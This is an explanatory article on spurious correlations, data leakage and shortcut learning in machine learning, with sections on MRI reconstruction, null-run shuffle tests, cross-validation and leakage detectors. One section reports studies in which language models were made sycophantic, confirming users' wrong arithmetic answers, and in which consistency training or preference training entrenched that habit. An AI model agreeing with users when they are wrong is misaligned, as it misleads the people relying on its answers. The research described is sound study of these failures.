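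Many scanners enlarge their images by adding zeros in place of short waves they did not measure. A later step combines the signals from several detectors and turns these zeros into artificial values, so the calculated waves look like a complete set of measurements. Fast scans usually keep more of the long waves than of the short ones. In the enlarged data, the real measurements are all among the longer waves, so the test keeps an unusually large share of them.

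In one example, the test kept 17% of all the waves, which should represent a scan about six times as fast. But with the enlargement that many scanners apply by default, that 17% included 24% or 38% of the real measurements, depending on how strongly the selection favoured long waves. The test therefore represented a scan only 4.1 or 2.6 times as fast.

Shimron and colleagues started with raw data and added the processing themselves to measure its effect. Enlargement reduced a neural network's measured error by 38% to 41%, and heavy JPEG compression reduced it by 36% to 44%. Two older kinds of algorithm showed the same bias. The compressed pictures looked worse, but the error fell because the reference image had gone through the same compression. Networks trained on enlarged data performed up to 47% worse on data that had not been enlarged. Some details of the meniscus, a part of the knee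 that often tears, became barely visible.

Shimron and colleagues accept that processed data can be useful for ranking algorithms, which developers sometimes say is all they want to do, but point out that researchers also compare speed-ups between papers. A careful team that tests on raw data may look worse than a team whose reported tenfold speed-up is really twofold. The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) recommends training only on raw measurements and, if only zeros have been added to them, cropping those out.

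Some data that look raw also contain processed values. Most clinical scanners skip some measurements and calculate them from the signals of several detectors. Public databases may then present the result as complete, as Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025) explain in *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*. An algorithm tested on such data is scored partly on how well it reproduces the scanner's estimates. In the extreme case, the test hides only the values that the scanner never measured, and the algorithm can appear to make no error. They derived a limit on the error such a test can report and checked it on a small artificial image, where the limit was slightly lower when the scanner had skipped half the measurements than when it had made them all.

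Standard scores can miss a dangerous error even when the data are sound. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculated that if an algorithm erases a small, 100-cubic-millimetre stroke, a common quality score changes by only about 0.03 decibels, equivalent to a 0.7% rise in average squared error. The score averages over the whole brain, so erasing the stroke barely affects it, even though the error could alter the diagnosis.

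Radiologists might notice such errors, but researchers seldom report asking them. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 that recorded both a standard score and a human assessment of the same data. The true number could be higher, because they relied on what the studies' titles, abstracts and keywords mentioned. They did not estimate how often scanners in use erase real lesions.

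### How language models learn to agree

Developers train language models partly on examples of good answers. If the examples leave out certain situations, a model can learn the right behaviour for the wrong reason.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used this effect to create sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. They trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user suggests an answer and asks whether it is right. In every training example, the user was right and the response confirmed the answer. Because the training data had no wrong suggestions, a model could fit it either by checking the arithmetic or by agreeing with every suggestion. When the researchers later gave wrong suggestions, many models confirmed them.

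They then applied consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer across different versions of a question or repeated attempts at it. Some of these methods generate several answers and keep those that agree or score highest. They are cheap because they need no human-checked answers, but a model can give the same wrong answer each time.

Suppose a model confirms 60% of users' wrong answers and corrects the rest. When the format of the question changes, 90% of its confirmations stay the same, but only 50% of its corrections do. Keeping only the consistent answers as new training data leaves 54 confirmations and 20 corrections from every 100 answers. This unintentionally raises the share of confirmations from 60% to 73%.

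Sycophancy decreased in only 25% of 174 experimental runs. One method, in which the model revises its own draft, increased sycophancy by an average of 7.8 percentage points. Training on a single answer to each question, with no selection or revision, left it almost unchanged (−0.7 points), which suggests that selecting or revising the answers caused the increase.

Among the Llama 3.1 models, consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in versions that had not already been trained to follow instructions, but had almost no average effect in versions that had. The researchers had deliberately made all these models sycophantic, so the results do not show how often ordinary training has this effect.

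Another group of models had learned a cue planted in restaurant reviews, where mentions of the ambience were correlated with particular ratings. Consistency training reduced reliance on the cue in half of 173 runs and increased it or left it unchanged in the rest. Training models to give consistent answers is therefore not a dependable way to remove an irrelevant cue.

### What preferences reward by accident

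Developers also show people two answers to the same question and train the model to favour the kind of answer that people choose. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe two ways in which this can reward something irrelevant, such as length or emojis. In a simplified version, the model predicts that answer A beats answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = w₁ × (difference in quality) + w₂ × (difference in the cue).

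Training adjusts w₁ and w₂ to raise the probability of the choices people made. Each pair changes w₂ in proportion to the winner's cue minus the loser's, multiplied by the probability the model gives to the wrong choice. At the start this probability is one half for every pair, so the first change depends on the average difference in the cue. If winning answers contain more emojis on average, the model starts to favour emojis, even if nobody chose an answer because of them.

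A model can also learn to rely on a cue when winners and losers have the same amount of it on average. Suppose that in half the pairs, the winner is three units better in quality and one unit longer. In the other half, it is one unit better and one unit shorter. Once w₁ has reached 1, the model gives the wrong choice a probability of 5% in the pairs with the larger quality gap and 27% in those with the smaller gap. The pairs with the smaller gap now have more effect on training, and their winners are shorter, so the model learns to favour short answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) presents a method for offsetting average differences in style and notes that this second effect remains after the averages are equal.

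Collecting more preferences of the same kind does not help, because both effects come from how the cue and answer quality vary together in the data.

Moya and colleagues reduce them by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the cue. They pick the winner of each tie at random, which pushes the model towards treating the two answers alike. A tie has no effect if the model already treats its answers alike, so they choose ties for which the model's preference is strongest.

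They tested this on a language model with about a billion parameters. In one task, the model recommended hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age went with better hotels during training but worse ones in the test. The model was right 92.1% of the time with 500 ties chosen this way and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In another task, safe answers usually contained more emojis during training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones, so even with chosen ties the model often preferred an unsafe answer.

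Both tasks used cues that the researchers had planted and could change without affecting quality. Natural cues are harder to separate from each other and from quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that discouraging long answers can make a model rely more on related cues, such as agreement with the user or a confident tone. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more information, and the paper cites evidence that balancing length in the data can lower accuracy.

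Researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) recreates this supposed cause to study it, adding the sentence "Yes, you are right." to its data so that agreement correlates with correct answers. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, 2026) measured sycophancy at every major training stage of three open models and found that it was usually well established before preference training began. Preferences can therefore teach a model to be sycophantic, but they are probably not the main reason these three models are.

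### How much evidence there is of harm

Documented harm requires evidence that a model's output changed a decision and that the decision injured someone. In a near miss, a model that learned an unsafe relationship is almost deployed before someone stops it. Laboratory demonstrations show that a relationship can form or fail, but no user depends on the result.

| Case | Kind of evidence | What did not happen |
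|---|---|---|
| Asthma and pneumonia | Near miss | The researchers did not use the neural networks on patients |
| Fetal ultrasound | Laboratory test on real patients' images | No doctor acted on the measurements |
| MRI reconstruction | Laboratory demonstration with real scans | No radiologist made a diagnosis from the images |
| Flipped breast images | Laboratory demonstration | The researchers created the correlation on purpose |
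| Sycophancy, hotels and emojis | Laboratory demonstrations | No user relied on the answers |

None of these studies documents an injury, and only the pneumonia project was a near miss. There is much more laboratory evidence, and it strongly supports the conclusion that models can learn such relationships and that ordinary validation can miss them. It cannot show how often people are harmed, because the researchers chose the conditions and, in several cases, planted the cue.

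These studies document no injuries, but this is only weak evidence that injuries are rare, since none of the studies set out to count them. Injuries would also be hard to recognise. If a hospital sent a patient with asthma home and the patient died, the death would look like any other from pneumonia. If an algorithm erased a small stroke from a scan, the radiologist would see a normal brain, and only the raw measurements or a second scan could show that anything was missing.

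## Tests that expose these errors and habits that prevent them

Ordinary validation often misses these errors, but a null run, which tests the pipeline on data with no signal, can expose them. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the pipeline.

### How to do a null run

1. Start from the earliest version of the data available, before any smoothing, filtering or filling in.
2. Remove the signal by shuffling the labels among the rows, or by replacing the inputs with random noise or a constant.
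3. Run every step again, including those that people usually do once in advance, such as batch correction, feature selection and the choice of a smoothing window.
4. Record the test score, then repeat with a new shuffle or new noise.

The AUC should average about 0.5 when the labels are shuffled or the inputs are replaced with noise or a constant. Shuffling the labels preserves the relationships among the inputs, so it gives a realistic baseline for a search through thousands of columns. Replacing the inputs with noise keeps each label attached to its hospital, file format or software settings, so it exposes processing steps that treat the classes differently. In the tumour example, noise images put through the laboratory's two software settings would still come out brighter for tumours. Constant inputs give the clearest result, as the all-zero cancer table did.

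Shuffled labels also provide a p-value. If b of m shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one,

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If none of 999 shuffles scores as well as the real labels, p is (0 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.001. When the labels are unrelated to the inputs, their real order is as likely to score best as any of the 999 shuffled orders, so its chance of doing so is 1 in 1,000. Without the added ones, p would be zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

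### Shuffling at the wrong point

Shuffling the labels after preprocessing can make a faulty pipeline look sound. In the example with 50 cases, an analyst picked the best 100 of 5,000 noise variables and got a cross-validated error of about 3%. If the analyst shuffles the labels after the selection, the chosen variables no longer match them and the error rises to about 50%. None of 999 shuffled runs comes close to 3%, so p is 0.001 and the result looks significant even though the variables are noise. If the analyst instead shuffles the labels before the selection, each run picks 100 new variables that match the shuffled labels. The error is again about 3%, which shows that the pipeline is faulty.

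Shuffling labels across hospitals can hide a different fault, because it breaks the link between hospital and illness that makes batch correction risky. Shuffling within each hospital preserves that link, so if the score stays high, the model is probably recognising the hospital. But if everyone at a hospital has the same diagnosis, shuffling within it changes nothing.

Shuffle tests can be unreliable on time series because shuffling individual values destroys the autocorrelation. Shuffled copies of two series of ten-term averages behave like raw noise, so the shuffle test has the same 45% false-alarm rate as the usual test.

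If the raw values are independent, the analyst can shuffle them and then repeat the smoothing. If they are autocorrelated, the analyst can shift the series by a random number of positions and move the values that fall off the end to the start. A series of 100 values allows only 99 such shifts, so p cannot fall below 0.01. The analyst can also cut the series into blocks much longer than the autocorrelation lasts and shuffle the blocks. No block is long enough for a random walk, so the analyst should shuffle its steps and add them up again.

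### Splitting before any step learns from the data

The simplest preventive habit is to split the data first and fit every step on the training rows only. The analyst uses those rows to compute averages for scaling, choose values for filling gaps and select features, then applies the results unchanged to the test rows.

A two-sided smoother is unsafe for forecasting even if the data are split first, because it uses later values to smooth earlier ones. A one-sided smoother is safe but adds a delay. An average of the present value and the k − 1 before it trails a steady trend by (k − 1)/2 steps, or 4.5 steps for ten terms. This average also creates the same waves in noise as a centred one, so it does not prevent false correlations between two smoothed series.

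The train-test split should separate the data by whatever will be new when people use the model. Predictions about new patients need a split by patient, predictions for new hospitals need a split by hospital, and forecasts need a split by date. Baygin and colleagues warn that repeating a split at the wrong level gives a more stable estimate that is still wrong.

Korkmaz tested how the choice of split affects a model that predicts three-year survival from gene activity, using 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies. The model's AUC was 0.717 with a random split and 0.682 when each test held out a whole study. Even with whole studies held out, a scan for near-duplicates flagged 21,435 pairs with one sample in the training data and the other in the test data. Each sample had about 21 partners on average, so most pairs are probably similar tumours, not copies.

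### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation extends this habit to the choice of a model or its settings:

1. Divide the patients, or whatever units are independent, into outer folds.
2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the rest into inner folds.
3. For each candidate pipeline, fit every step on all but one of the inner folds and score it on the remaining one. Repeat until each inner fold has served once, and average the scores.
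4. Refit the best candidate on all the data outside the outer fold, then score it once on that fold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every outer fold and average the outer scores.

The result estimates how well the whole procedure works, including model selection. To get the final model, the analyst runs the inner search once on all the data.

With 5 outer folds, 5 inner folds and 20 candidates, nested cross-validation needs 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 fits. Baygin and colleagues note that the extra computation may add little if the analyst fixed the model in advance and has a large, untouched test set.

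Korkmaz ran nested cross-validation on three columns of noise to choose the strength of a penalty. The three outer folds led to penalties of 0.93, 0.84 and 0.003, and the outer AUC averaged 0.45. The inner search always selects a setting, and the outer folds test whether the model with that setting predicts well. If the analyst looks at the outer score, changes the pipeline and tries again, the outer folds become part of the search and no longer provide an independent test.

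### Correcting for the number of tests

Analysts who test many relationships need a stricter significance threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, 0.05 becomes 0.0025, and the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 64% to about 5%. With 10,000 inputs and 50 examples, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to pass.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni: it limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results instead of the chance of any false alarm. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and accepts the first k results. Suppose the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts the first three results, while Bonferroni accepts only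 the first. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence.

Both corrections require a complete count of the tests, including any the analyst ran and forgot. They also require more shuffles, because a p-value as low as 0.0025 is possible only with at least 399. If every shuffled run repeats the entire search, the resulting p-value already accounts for the search and needs no further correction.

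### External data and deliberate change

External data, which come from another place or time, expose chance correlations and most leakage, but they can reproduce a processing artefact if they are processed the same way. In the study of children's vocalisations, for example, the same software would create the same false correlation in recordings from new families. Only different processing, such as counting by hand, would expose it.

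Non-causal correlations can remain even when variables are processed independently. Suppose X and Y each equal a common cause C plus independent noise, and C and both noise terms are normally distributed with variance 1. The correlation between X and Y is 0.5. If there were no C and X caused Y, with Y equal to X/2 plus normal noise of variance 1.5, the pairs of values would have exactly the same distribution, so collecting more pairs could not distinguish the two cases.

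Setting X at random can show whether X affects Y or a third variable, C, causes both. The correlation between X and Y remains if X affects Y and disappears if C causes both. Data from a place where C never varies can also help, because a correlation caused by C disappears there without any intervention.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a network to recognise cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose images have different tints. In the training data, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from the other. The network was 99.0% accurate on held-out images with the same imbalance, but only 55.3% accurate when each hospital supplied equal numbers of healthy and cancerous images. Changing the mix of images from the same two hospitals was enough to expose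 the shortcut.

### How well leakage detectors work

Korkmaz's bioLeak package refits preprocessing within each fold, then checks the model for signs of leakage. One check shuffles the labels. To save time, Korkmaz's simulations compared the shuffled labels with the model's existing predictions instead of refitting the model. The table shows how often this check raised an alarm in data with no real signal.

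| Leak added to the data | 100 examples | 250 to 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 6–9% |
| Each person's average outcome | 85% | 100% |
| Each batch's average outcome | 89% | 100% |
| A noisy copy of the outcome | 100% | 100% |
| A future measurement | 9% | 6–9% |

The future measurement went undetected because, in data without real signal, it contained no information about the outcome. The false alarm rate on clean data is slightly above the nominal 5%. Refitting the model for every shuffle corrects this, but Korkmaz estimated that it would have lengthened the simulations from 75 minutes to over 100 hours.

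These detection rates do not apply to data with real signal, where the check also flagged 84% of clean pipelines. It detects any match between predictions and labels, legitimate or not. In the ovarian cancer data, a clean workflow with an AUC of 0.61 and a deliberately leaky one with an AUC of 0.81 both had a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles.

The package therefore includes other checks. One flags any single input that predicts the outcome suspiciously well. It missed the noisy copy of the outcome in the ovarian data because the copy scored 0.54, below the threshold of 0.9. Another check, on all the inputs together, did separate the leaky workflow (p = 0.01) from the clean one (p = 0.27), but it too can respond to real signal. Korkmaz did not simulate ordinary preprocessing leakage and states that the package cannot prove that leakage is absent. No check can recover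 which rows came from the same patient if nobody recorded it.

Other tools look for leakage in the code. Many analysts work in notebooks, which divide a program into cells that can run in any order. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) explains that running cells out of order can mix training and test data, and describes tools that trace data from cell to cell.

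*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an extension for a popular code editor that flags three faults: training on test rows, preprocessing the training and test data together, and testing repeatedly on the same data. It also suggests repairs. For the preprocessing fault, it moves the train-test split to an earlier line. For repeated testing, it inserts a placeholder where the analyst must supply new test data, because editing the code can't undo the earlier use of the old data.

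Truong and colleagues tried the extension on 31 files and with three student volunteers, who were very satisfied. They did not measure how accurately it detects leakage and relied on earlier results for the analyser inside it. They warn that the automatic repairs may need checking. Their printed example supports this warning because it lists the outputs of the split in the wrong order, which would put test inputs in the variable for training labels, though this may only be a misprint.

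Roth cites a different analyser with a precision of 93%, but precision does not measure how many leaks the tool misses. A code analyser also cannot detect processing done before the code begins, such as normalisation that someone else applied to a downloaded dataset.

### Finding the shortcuts a text classifier uses

Anyone can test whether a model uses a pattern by changing that pattern in the input and checking whether the output changes. *UNMASK* automates this for text. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns as true-or-false rules, such as whether a sentence contains "never". The software keeps a rule if it remains associated with a label after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction and is also associated with that label in a separate part of the data. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning. If the classifier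 becomes less confident in the associated label, it was using the pattern.

The researchers trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then tested whether the models used ten patterns in the data. BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though it made one label's odds ten times higher.

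Tests of 13 word patterns in two film-review datasets found none that BERT relied on. The edits had to preserve the reviewer's opinion, so they presumably replaced one word of praise or criticism with another that the model could use instead.

The rules can also help correct a model. In a task on toxic comments, the researchers used them to build balanced groups of examples and retrained BERT's last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to the 70.1% that earlier work reached with hand-labelled groups. The same method brought no improvement on the sentence task, but a different method raised BERT's accuracy from 52% to 65% on a test in which shared words are misleading.

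The method cannot find shortcuts, such as a writing style, that do not fit a true-or-false rule. The edits may also change more than the intended pattern. In a check of 100 edited texts, 94 kept their correct label. When several patterns occurred together, the software removed them all at once, so the measured effect can exaggerate the importance of any one pattern.

### Correcting a model with few counterexamples

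Most correction methods need examples in which the shortcut fails, and these may be scarce. Delzer and Bender compared five methods on datasets with few such examples. Most of the datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight training images and two validation images for each rare combination of class and shortcut. The one other dataset had about 1,500 images of ovarian follicles.

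The table shows the accuracy of four of the methods, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut. Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on a balanced set. Group DRO gives more weight to the combinations with the largest errors. RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to the shortcut. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the model's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

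| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Reweighting | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's tint | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
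| Maturity of a follicle | Size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD did best in six of the nine versions of the tasks, but it had considerable help from its teacher, a model that stood in for a human expert and was trained on unbiased data. Developers with a shortcut problem usually lack such data. In a second version of the cancer task, CFKD did not improve average accuracy and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42% to 36%. Reweighting was at a disadvantage because it reused training images that the network had usually already learned perfectly.

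The other methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. When Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels with software that groups images by the features behind each decision, they got usable ones for only five of the nine versions. In one of those five, the labels were correct for only 20% of the images in a rare group. They also had to pick out the groups by eye, because automatic clustering almost never worked.

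Scarce data also make it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. If a rare group has only two validation images, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right 80% of the time has a 64% chance of scoring 100%, and one that is right half the time has a 25% chance.

A small clean dataset may help more than a sophisticated correction. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) tuned a teacher network on a small, carefully chosen set of images and used it to guide a second network trained on a large, biased set. In many cases, the second network performed about as well as one trained on unbiased data. The method does not require labeling the shortcut in every image, but someone must still know enough about likely shortcuts to choose the clean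 set.

### A checklist for surgical AI

Checklists prompt researchers to decide and report how they will test a model. For *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 92 experts to agree on the main faults in tests of AI for surgical video. This produced a list of 18 pitfalls and 124 recommended practices. The pitfalls include poor data splits and misleading cues such as a particular camera, surgical team or operating-room layout. The recommendations include setting the data split before the analysis and reporting results that did not improve. The researchers intend each study to choose from the list rather than treat it as "an exhaustive checklist".

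They also showed that the patient is the right unit of analysis for surgical video, because a single operation yields thousands of similar frames. Treating those frames as independent made the confidence intervals too narrow, by a factor of about 2 for outlining instruments and up to 13 for recognising surgical actions.

In a review of 46 papers from a leading conference in 2023, only 47% clearly reported an untouched test set, and in 37% it was unclear whether there was one. In a simpler review of 89 papers from the 2025 conference, it was unclear in 74%. Neither review shows whether the checklist reduces poor reporting.

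### What each check misses

The table matches each error with a habit and a check, and gives the main blind spot of the check.

| Error | Habit that prevents it | Check that exposes it | What the check cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance correlation among many inputs | Correct for every test tried | Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search | Searches that the analyst leaves out of the rerun |
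| False correlation between smoothed series | Compare raw values or their changes | Shuffle independent raw values, then smooth | A common cause of both series |
| Two-sided smoothing in a forecast | Use a one-sided smoother | Put a noise series through the pipeline | Smoothing done before the data arrived |
| Choosing features or models with test labels | Nested cross-validation | Shuffle the labels before any selection | Changes made by hand after seeing the score |
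| One patient in both training and test data | Split by patient | Compare the score with that of a split by patient | Patients whose identity nobody recorded |
| Batch correction that marks the label | Measure a similar mix of patients in every batch | Replace the inputs with noise, keeping labels and batches | Real differences between machines |
| Processing that differs between classes | Process every example identically | Process new data independently | Faults that both kinds of processing share |
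| Non-causal correlation mistaken for a cause | Record likely common causes | Intervene, or test where the common cause has changed | Effects outside the conditions tested |
| Shortcut in a trained model | Balance the training data | Edit the feature and compare the outputs | Features that nobody thought to edit |
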